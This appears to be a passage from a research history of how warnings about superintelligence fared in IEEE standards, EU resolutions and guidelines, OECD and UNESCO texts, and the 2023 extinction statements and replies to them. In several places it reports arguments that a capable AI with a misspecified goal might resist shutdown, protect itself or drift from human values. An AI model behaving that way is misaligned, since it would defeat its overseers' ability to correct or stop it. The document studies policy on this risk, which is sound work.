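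These projects came from the same document as the AGI chapter, and IEEE said that anyone could join their working groups for free. None of the early projects covered superintelligence, because no such system existed to examine. Companies were already selling systems that could be biased or opaque, or could mishandle personal data, so a working group could examine those and agree on tests. IEEE approved the transparency and privacy projects before the public had commented on the document, so criticism of the AGI chapter can't explain why they went first.

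### The fail-safe standard

The fail-safe project, P7009, is the closest to the AGI chapter. Havens submitted the request in May 2017, and the IEEE approved it that June. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that a system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm "users, society, and the environment", so developers and operators need clear technical criteria for safely ending failed or compromised operations. The standard was also to include procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong.

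About 30 people were to work on the project under the IEEE's Reliability Society, and they hoped to have the standard ready for final approval by October 2019. The IEEE approved it in May 2024 and published it that July, seven years after authorising the work. The abstract in IEEE (2024) repeats the first and last sentences of the original scope almost word for word but omits the middle one, about the planned procedures for measuring and certifying. Because abstracts are short, the omission alone does not show that the working group dropped those procedures.

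Two of the AGI committee's five goals, graceful failure and shutdown, have counterparts in the project. The working group was concerned with failures caused by harsh or changing environments, worn parts and a system's poor model of its surroundings. The last of these overlaps with the AGI committee's worry about unfamiliar conditions. Both groups also wanted people to be able to stop a system safely.

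They had different reasons for wanting this. If a delivery robot's brake sensor breaks, the robot should detect the fault and stop, and a fail-safe standard can require a mechanism for that and a way to test it. But a very capable system with the wrong goal might work perfectly and still avoid being switched off, because shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal. Neither the project request nor the abstract mentions a system with a reason to resist shutdown, which was the most distinctive part of the AGI committee's argument, although "compromised operations" could be stretched to include this case.

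The AGI committee had also considered fail-safes a backup and wanted developers to choose designs that would be safe without them. P7009 therefore covers the protection that the committee had ranked second. None of the early standards projects covered its first choice, a system whose goals give it no reason to cause harm. This is understandable, because engineers have long experience with fail-safes such as emergency brakes and very little with proving that a machine has good goals.

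Emil Vlad, an engineer who commented on version 2, pointed out that some systems cannot safely stop. An aircraft's flight management system can cause an accident by switching itself off, so it needs a backup or a reduced mode that keeps working. Vlad asked the initiative to add the term "operate-safe" alongside "fail-safe". The same objection applies to the AGI committee's fifth goal, because an operator who can always shut a system down may still have no safe moment to do it if hospitals or power grids depend on it.

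The similarity between the AGI chapter and the fail-safe standard does not prove that one drew on the other. Engineers were designing fail-safe brakes and reactors long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The IEEE called *Ethically Aligned Design* and its contributors the inspiration for the whole 7000 series, but that is weak evidence for the origin of any particular clause. The working group built an evidence base from published literature to help it write the standard, and Wallace introduces the public release of that evidence base in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. If it includes Soares on corrigibility or Amodei on accidents, some of the AGI chapter's thinking probably reached the working group, but the resemblance is more likely a coincidence if the sources are all on robotics and reliability. The same group has continued its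 work, and IEEE (2024) records the approval of a follow-on project, 7009.1, in November 2024.

### Coding the changes

The table applies the coding scheme to six claims from the 2016 chapter. It also covers the eight principles and executive summary of the first edition, and the project request and abstract of IEEE 7009.

| Claim in the 2016 AGI chapter | First edition, 2019 | IEEE 7009 |
|---|---|---|
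| A capable system with a badly specified goal is dangerous | Removed | Reworded, weaker: a system that keeps running after a malfunction is dangerous |
| Such systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources | Removed | Removed |
| Systems must accept shutdown and not resist it | Removed | Reworded, weaker: people need criteria for ending failed operations |
| Systems must fail gracefully | Removed | Moved: the subject of a voluntary standard |
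| Operators must be able to understand a system's reasoning | Reworded: the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable" | Removed |
| Superintelligence must serve all humanity | Removed | Removed |

The five removals in the middle column all result from one decision to leave out a chapter, so counting them separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence that editors were singling out catastrophic claims. The chapters on weapons and extended reality were left out in the same way. The one entry that is not a removal is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the general principles committee already had a transparency principle in 2016 that did not depend on the AGI chapter.

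The last column is more informative, although it rests on the assumption that the chapter influenced the standard at all. The claims with counterparts in the standard are about stopping a machine and making it fail safely, which a working group can turn into procedures. These claims also gained force by becoming part of a voluntary standard. The claims about what a superintelligence would want, and whom it should serve, have no counterpart, so an engineer could use the standard without learning that people had worried about a machine resisting being switched off.

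## What official reports and ethics guidelines kept and cut, 2016–2021

The IEEE gave only "timing reasons" for leaving the chapter on superintelligence out of its first edition, and one case can't show whether other bodies treated warnings about superintelligence the same way. The European Parliament left a more detailed record. In 2016 its members disagreed over a sentence about human survival, and readers can follow that sentence through the draft, the proposed amendments, the committee version and the adopted text.

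### The survival of the species

In January 2015, the month of the open letter on AI research, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and the law. The group dealt mainly with liability, such as who pays when a robot injures somebody. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was responsible for the resulting *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), dated 31 May. It begins with recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give reasons for a resolution but contain no requests. According to recital I, AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades", and if nobody prepared for this, humanity might lose the ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

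The whole warning of 2014 had therefore entered an official document about damages and insurance. Galanos traced famous people's statements into EU policy documents, and the recital looks like an example, although the draft gives no source for it. Another recital expresses the hope that society will share the benefits of AI "while as far as possible avoiding potential pitfalls". That is very close to the 2015 letter's "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

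In October the European Parliament published the committee members' amendments, five of which concerned recital I.

| Proposed by | Change to the recital |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete it |
| Axel Voss | Keep AI surpassing human intellect, and cut control, destiny and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Keep the danger, but place it "at some future point" and call for close monitoring |
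| Notis Marias | Keep the danger, but have AI surpass humans only "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Keep the danger, but replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" |

The committee's version of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), includes only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This combines Delvaux's timing with Voss's cut, and it does not explain why surpassing human capacity would matter. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the full Parliament adopted on 16 February, kept the sentence unchanged. Members were willing to change the text at that stage, since they removed a different recital, on lost jobs and a possible tax on robots.

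None of the five amendments included a printed reason. Kallas also wanted a recital on European regulation to begin "once technologies emerge and mature", which suggests a general reluctance to legislate for things that did not yet exist. Voss's motives are harder to infer because his amendment ended mid-phrase.

The committee also cut the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and its mention of robots that might one day become self-aware. It therefore seems to have been cutting speculation in general, hopeful as well as frightening, rather than singling out catastrophe, although it kept an opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague.

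Meanwhile, Parliament's demands grew stronger. In the draft, Delvaux called for "short-term verification" of the results of research programmes. In the adopted resolution, Parliament called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and added a paragraph calling it essential that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Both requests are in the numbered paragraphs, where Parliament makes its requests, so they have more force than a recital. Under the coding scheme for drafts, the members' changes count as removing the claim about survival and moving the concern about control to a more prominent place, without the reason for it.

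No inspector could check compliance with the new paragraph. The draft's model licence for robot designers was more practical, because it called for "kill switches". But the switches only had to be "consistent with reasonable design objectives", a qualification as open to abuse as the "where applicable and feasible" that Havens disliked in the Asilomar principles.

The European Parliament's recommendations were not binding. According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), the European Commission could refuse them as long as it gave its reasons. Parliament passed the resolution by about three to one, though the reported counts differ. EU Reporter gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the summary in Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

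### Two American reports that gave reasons

Two American reports in 2016 discussed superintelligence and explained why they gave it little weight. In September, a panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to do so soon.

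Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, started and funded the Stanford study, and his 2014 founding memorandum included loss of control among the topics worth examining. The 2016 panel had the narrower task of describing how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, so its finding that AI posed no imminent threat does less to rebut claims of catastrophic risk than it seems to. Bostrom and Muehlhauser did not consider the threat imminent either, but still wanted safety work to begin early.

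The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, in October 2016. The committee agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do nearly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and paying for research on more distant ones.

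This is a better argument than calling the fears science fiction, and in 2016 it was probably close to right. Research on how to make a system do what its designers intend is useful whether the system is a delivery robot or a superintelligence. But the argument works only while catastrophic and everyday risks call for overlapping policies. A government that takes catastrophe seriously might require a licence to train the most capable models, or forbid some experiments, while one that worries only about privacy and faulty products has no reason to do either. So the committee's conclusion could only be temporary, and someone would have to recognise when it no longer held.

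### The EU expert group's most controversial page

The 52 members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) publicly disagreed about superintelligence. Their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, described five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The group said it had not agreed on how worrying any of the five were. It called the discussion of the longer-term concerns "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

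The passage on longer-term concerns takes up less than a page. The group conceded that all current AI was limited to particular domains and that the long-term concerns were "by their very nature speculative". It said their probability might be very low but the harm could in some cases be very high, so it recommended keeping them in view and spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

The examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The group explained in a footnote that even if designers had carefully given a self-improving system human values, nothing would guarantee that its successors kept them. This argument combines Good's intelligence explosion with Bostrom's worry about goals. The group told researchers in the area to observe safety conditions and an "ethics of risk". In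 another footnote, it warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments. The Commission presented the final guidelines on 8 April.

| December 2018 draft | April 2019 final text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term concerns are one of five critical concerns, in the chapter on ethical purpose | They are still one of five, among examples near the end | Moved |
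| Self-improving AGI might lose its alignment with human values | AGI appears in a footnote, with the remark that many people consider such concerns unrealistic | Reworded, much weaker |
| The probability may be very low but the harm very high | The impact is high and developments are uncertain | Reworded |
| Society should invest in reducing the uncertainty | The topics call for regular assessment | Reworded, weaker |
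| Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers | No mention of suffering | Removed |

The group therefore kept the heading and the general argument for caution, but not the explanation of how a well-designed system could become dangerous, which is the part an engineer would need. The IEEE, by contrast, dropped the subject when it left out a chapter.

### Thomas Metzinger's account

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described them as lukewarm and deliberately vague, and wrote that they "ignore long-term risks".

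That goes too far, because the final text has a paragraph on them. Another sentence from the same article is more accurate. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes Metzinger as writing that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, had helped Metzinger prepare some text late in the process, but none of it reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed that industry uses ethics debates to delay regulation. Häggström was not a neutral witness, since he had co-written the rejected text, but his post confirms that the group was offered more material and declined it.

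Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He had been assigned to help draw up the group's list of them, which included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry members pushed to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an earlier leaked draft had listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", but the group had already changed this to "critical concerns" in the December draft, before the public could comment.

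Companies had enough members in the group to press their case. AlgorithmWatch counted 23 from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 44 percent of the total, and lobbying associations also had seats. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* complained that business representatives held a majority and that only a handful of members came from civil society. Companies alone did not make up a majority, so whether business had one depends on who counts as a business representative.

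Industry pressure explains the loss of the red lines well, because a firm that sells opaque software has an obvious reason to oppose a ban on AI that people can't understand. It explains the weakening of the AGI passage less well, because a footnote about machines that don't exist would not have hurt Nokia or Airbus. Members could also have disliked that passage for reasons other than profit. AlgorithmWatch, which is not an ally of the industry lobby, took long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) but objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive while existing models already need governing. A group that included Metzinger, people from industry and people who shared AlgorithmWatch's view could easily have ended up with the same footnote without anyone lobbying for it.

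A year later, two ethicists from the group made a further complaint in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, writing that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its 2020 White Paper on AI. So even a stronger passage in the guidelines might not have had much more influence on Commission policy.

### The OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. It contains five principles and does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. The closest is the principle on robustness, security and safety, under which AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. This would rule out a superintelligence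 that resisted its operators, but also ordinary faults such as bad brakes in a car. In 2024 governments revised the text and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm. The IEEE's AGI committee had asked for these means of control in 2016, but the revision again left out the theory behind them.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Its member states agreed that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that a human should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse. In a passage on the long term, the *Recommendation* warns that AI could challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency, with consequences for dignity and human self-understanding. This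 worry is philosophical and concerns life alongside AI rather than human survival.

UNESCO's wording on irreversible decisions could cover a good deal of catastrophic risk, including the use of AI to launch weapons. But like the delegation rule in the IEEE's first edition, it does not cover a system that takes control without anyone deciding to hand it over.

### What reviewers counted

By 2019 so many organisations had published AI principles that researchers began to survey them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents and grouped the values in them into eleven principles. Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines topic by topic. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the principles in 36 prominent documents into eight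 themes.

| Review | Documents | Privacy | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 56% | 81% | 71% (with responsibility) |
| Hagendorff | 22 | About 80% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 97% | 100% | 97% |

The reviews' figures for privacy range from just over half of documents to nearly all, so they depend heavily on which documents the reviewers chose and how generously they coded them. The ranking of topics is more reliable than any one percentage.

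None of the three reviews has a category for AGI or existential risk, but this doesn't mean that no document mentioned them. The reviewers knew of at least two that did: the expert group's final text has a footnote on AGI, and one of the Asilomar principles is about superintelligence. A reviewer who creates categories from what most documents contain will put such passages under something broader, such as safety. Fjeld and colleagues counted "consideration of long-term effects", which they found in about a third of their documents, but that category would also include concerns about jobs in 2050. The reviews support the claim that catastrophe was not among the main themes of AI ethics by 2020, but they can't show how many drafters had considered it and decided to leave it out.

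Hagendorff suggested that guidelines favoured privacy, fairness and accountability because engineers can most easily turn these topics into mathematics or software, and companies had already built tools for them. The same pressure favours checkable clauses in standards, although the guidelines, unlike standards, had no test of conformity. If Hagendorff is right, drafters could have left out catastrophic risk even if they believed in it, because nobody had a tool for it that they could recommend.

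### Were the reasons good enough?

The EU expert group said the difficulty was that its members disagreed. That is a good reason for a group of 52 to take no position on when AGI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to drop the explanation in the footnote, since the group could have described the argument and recorded the disagreement, as it did in December. By April, it still recorded the disagreement but had cut most of the argument.

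A second reason was the shortage of evidence. The group had called long-term concerns speculative, and the Stanford panel had looked for machines with their own long-term goals and found none. Both assessments were fair at the time. But the draft argued for attention because of the size of the possible harm, and the group was not entirely consistent about its probability. It wrote that the probability might be very low, but said in a footnote that nobody can compute the probability of a "black swan", an event so rare that people may never have observed one.

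How much to spend depends heavily on the missing probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify enormous expense, while a one-in-ten-billion chance amounts to less than one. Two people can therefore accept the group's reasoning and still disagree completely about what to spend, because they find different probabilities plausible. The reasoning does support paying for research to find out which of them is closer, but the group weakened that recommendation.

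The third reason was scope, though drafters mostly left it implicit. It was strongest in Parliament, where Delvaux's draft requested a law on legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. A machine that might surpass humans in a few decades fell outside that period. A liability law also does little about extinction, because no one would remain to bring a claim. The Stanford panel could also cite its end date of 2030. This reason was weaker for the EU expert group, whose mandate, as quoted by Access Now, covered "future-related policy development" as well as ethical, legal and societal issues.

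People who worried about catastrophe replied that the combined result could be bad even if each body's reasons were sensible. If every committee leaves an unlikely disaster to someone with a better mandate or more evidence, nobody prepares for it. Metzinger thought Europe had only a few years left to influence the future of AI. A defender of the guidelines could answer that voluntary principles were never going to control a superintelligence, and that leaving a danger out of them did not stop research on it, which donors had been funding since 2015.

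The answer is reasonable for research but less convincing for governments, because officials who later wrote binding rules, including the EU's AI Act, started from these texts. The expert group's final guidelines call for regular assessment of the long-term concerns, but the group named nobody to carry it out and finished its own work in 2020.

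## The 2023 extinction statements and how professional societies answered

Campaigners brought the long-term concerns back to public attention in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and it reached 100 million active users in two months, according to BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing ‘pause’*. Unlike Hawking's audience in 2014, many people who read the new warnings had already used a machine that could hold a conversation.

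### The pause letter

The first new appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in late March. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, compared with the nearly 7,000 who had signed the institute's mild letter by the end of 2015.

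Bloomberg Law's *Rosy AI Outlook Takes Dark Shift* (2023) contrasted the letter with the upbeat one of 2015. The signatories now asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. Their notes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models. BCS pointed out that some of the researchers they cited disagreed with the letter.

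The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works cited in the notes. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* later reported that the letter had suggested superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". That is a reasonable reading of the sentence about nonhuman minds, but it is stronger than the wording people signed. Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, described the letter more mildly. Its notice, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, had a headline about a plea for "safer AI systems" and did not mention the halt until the first paragraph.

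Many of the signatories' proposals called for work by standards bodies and regulators. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted certification, watermarking of AI output and liability for harm. The protocols were meant to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a far stricter test than the precedent the institute cited, the OECD principle that AI should pose no unreasonable safety risk.

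### One sentence about extinction

In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

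The statement contains no mechanism, date, probability or remedy, so people worried about engineered pathogens and people worried about a machine that resists shutdown could both sign it. The 2015 letter, by contrast, listed research topics and did not mention catastrophe. The 2023 statement was a single sentence and easy to repeat, and Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) still used it to introduce the subject during the alarm of autumn 2026.

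The 2023 signatories were very different from the people who had made the warning famous in 2014. The statement listed Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety classed more than half of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists. Musk signed the pause letter but is not among those 50, and the organisers noticed that no executive from Meta had signed.

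Many of the signatories had been involved for years. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Eric Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind had signed the 2015 letter, and they now signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that catastrophe could also build up gradually, signed as well.

Galanos had objected that the warnings of 2014 to 2018 came from people who were eminent in other fields. That objection is much weaker against the 2023 list. Judging by the posts listed beside their names, 20 of the first 50 signatories worked for companies developing AI, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. They knew the technology well, but their warning is open to a different objection, because they stood to gain or lose a great deal from how governments responded.

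### Three answers from professional societies

In April 2023, between the two appeals, 19 current, incoming and former presidents of the AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective". They accepted that AI systems make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help bad actors and affect jobs. They did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause, and came closest when they encouraged the study of AI's "longer-term effects". They wanted governments to pay for research on large models and regulate applications "insightfully", and companies to give university researchers access to their systems. Most of the group were university professors, who would benefit from both the money and the access. The presidents signed as individuals, so the letter was not an official position of the society.

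BCS rejected the warning. On 7 June it invited signatures for a letter to the British government and industry, and it counted more than 1,370 when it announced the result. The letter, also printed in BCS's *The future of AI*, begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicts great benefits if people make the right choices about how to develop and use AI. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signatories did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

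The condition in that sentence weakens the denial, because the signatories did not explain what would happen if people made the wrong choices. Headline writers dropped the condition, as they had dropped the conditions in Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014. The BBC reported in its headline that experts "call AI a force for good", and BCS used a similar headline.

A signature on the BCS letter is also weak evidence of what someone thought about extinction. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* said that signatories agreed Britain could help lead international standards for AI, and someone could have signed mainly for that reason. One signatory chaired the group on securing AI at ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. The letter denied the catastrophe feared by people who had written a chapter for the IEEE.

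BCS had already argued against a pause in its paper on "growing up". Its best argument was that some companies, criminal groups and countries would ignore a pause and gain an advantage over those that complied. BCS preferred independent audits, monitored trials with regulators (known as "sandboxes") and professional registration. Registration suited the problem, but it also suited BCS, which registers computing professionals as part of its work.

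BCS also overstated the letter's demand, which made it easier to reject. It wrote that the Future of Life Institute had suggested "pausing all AI research and development", and that this would delay work on climate change and hunger. The letter had called for a pause only on the largest models and explicitly excluded AI development in general. The institute repeated this in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), two days after the date BCS gives for the letter.

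The ACM accepted more of the warning. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a post from its special interest group on AI, reproduces part of a 27 June statement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). In the statement, the ACM's policy experts wrote of a potential for "significant or even catastrophic harm" and thought existing safeguards would probably not be enough. But their principles cover familiar subjects: limits on use, ownership, personal data, the ability to correct a system, transparency, auditing, environmental impact and security.

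In October, the ACM's US policy committee warned schools and other institutions not to trust software that claims to detect AI-written text. It offered this technical expertise in response to what it called the "moral panic" over generative AI. The subject was different from June's, so the phrase need not be read as a retreat from the position taken then.

| Text, 2023 | Who supported it | What it accepted | What it rejected or left out |
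|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI leaders' letter | 19 past, present and incoming presidents, as individuals | Errors, bias, lost privacy, misuse and effects on jobs | Left out extinction, loss of control and a pause |
| BCS letter | Over 1,370 people | The need for standards, a code of conduct and well-funded regulation | Rejected the existential threat |
| ACM principles | The society's policy committees | Possible catastrophic harm, with weak safeguards | Left out extinction as a subject for its own principle |

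An IEEE volunteer's name on any of these letters is no evidence of the IEEE's own view.

The social amplification framework predicts that institutions with similar roles will change a warning in similar ways. This prediction failed for the danger itself. Three societies for computing professionals received much the same message within three months, and one denied it, one kept a version of it, and the leaders of the third left it out. The prediction was more accurate for remedies, since all three groups turned to professional responsibility, standards or auditing, and none supported a pause.

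Horvitz's two signatures suggest that the same person can pass on quite different messages depending on the group he signs with. In April, as a former AAAI president, he signed a letter that didn't mention extinction, and in May he signed a statement that was almost entirely about it. This is probably because the 19 presidents needed wording they could all accept, while the Center for AI Safety needed only people who already agreed with its sentence, though he may have changed his mind in between.

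### Later appeals

Campaigners demanded more in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists both present and future harms as reasons, starting with economic displacement and ending with human extinction.

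*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed plan for such a halt and is now in the AAAI's online library. Hosting the paper does not mean that the AAAI agrees with it. But in 2023 the AAAI's leaders did not mention even a six-month pause, and researchers can now debate a much longer one in the society's publications.

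By July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then develop faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to deliberately slow frontier AI development. John Schulman, who had signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of OpenAI, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

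The employees did not mention extinction. They described a less extreme danger than the 2023 sentence did, but they gave its cause and made a request specific enough for an official to act on. They also addressed BCS's point about a lopsided pause by saying that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. BCS's forecast has held up less well than its argument. Its experts had called it "somewhat misleading" to suggest that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six years. Three years later, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in a comment on the employees' statement that AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

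On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president about their "extreme concern" at the pace of AI development. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that they wanted the society to declare an emergency, and that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. In 2023, by contrast, the AAAI's leaders and BCS had publicly called for moderation.

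### Why surveys of researchers disagree

Open letters show who is willing to sign, while surveys should give a better idea of what researchers in general think. But survey results seem to contradict one another. A University College London (UCL) team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them and ranked sixteenth among the concerns. Malicious use ranked first, at 10.6 percent.

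Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called this a corrective to media hype. It is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' chief worry, but much weaker evidence that they think extinction unlikely, because respondents were asked for their biggest worry and not for a probability. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe but worries more about disinformation would not be counted in the 3.4 percent.

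The alignment and control of AI came up in 4.0 percent of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems in 2.0 percent, unspecified fears about safety in 1.6 percent and the loss of human agency in 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12 percent of answers, since the team could place an answer in more than one category. An answer about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would presumably count as malicious use, even though it describes a catastrophic risk.

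Karanam gives no response rate. People with strong feelings about a subject are often more willing to answer questions about it, so without the rate readers cannot judge how closely the 4,000 resemble the researchers who did not respond.

| Survey of AI researchers | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's, of the most-cited researchers | How human-level AI would turn out | Existential catastrophe: 8 percent probability on average |
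| Etzioni's, 2016 | When superintelligence would arrive | In more than 25 years: 67.5 percent; never: 25 percent |
| UCL team's | What worries the respondent most | Existential risk: 3.4 percent |
| Reported by Sandle, 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

The last survey is in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). One researcher could have given the typical answer to all four surveys by expecting superintelligence in 30 years, putting the chance of disaster at 8 percent, worrying more about criminals, and still wanting the companies to slow down. The surveys also covered different people in different years, and AI improved enormously over that time, so some of the disagreement is probably a real change of opinion.

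Wording has a large effect on poll results, even when the subject stays the same. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from a single year. Each pollster phrased the question differently, and the share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 percent.

In the UCL table, researchers mentioned privacy in 4.0 percent of answers and bias in 4.5 percent, barely more often than existential risk. Yet the reviews of ethics guidelines found privacy in most documents and had no category for existential risk. The gap between privacy and existential risk was therefore far larger in the guidelines than in researchers' worries. Hagendorff argues that guidelines favour problems for which engineers already have tools, which would explain such a gap. But the guidelines were written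 before the survey, when researchers may have worried less about extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A common objection to the 2023 statements is that they draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) compares the warnings to a Buddhist tale in which a hare, struck by a falling fruit, starts a stampede by announcing the end of the world. The paper argues that existential risk is amplified and given too much weight because it makes headlines easily, at the expense of fairness and long-disadvantaged groups. It also argues that the people issuing the warnings have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate, because their companies profit from AI.

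Jecker and colleagues call for a "wide-angle lens," taking existential risk seriously alongside other problems. They suggest reducing it by ordinary methods, such as preparing for crises and building safety into a system early, which the IEEE's AGI committee had recommended in 2016.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticised the evidence behind the warnings. They searched two large academic databases, found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found many bold claims with little support in these papers, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that assume consciousness. They concluded that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms, and that researchers should focus on the companies, infrastructure and politics around AI instead of the worst imaginable outcome.

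The review is a serious criticism of the journal literature. But it selected papers by phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", which would miss technical work that never mentions catastrophe, such as work on reward signals. The IEEE committee relied on that kind of work in 2016. Finding that many papers are badly argued also does not show whether they have drawn anyone's attention away from something else.

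Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *How people perceive AI risks*, they showed different portrayals of AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain in three online experiments. Even after dramatic warnings, people remained highly concerned about current problems such as discrimination and lost jobs, and more concerned about those than about threats to humanity.

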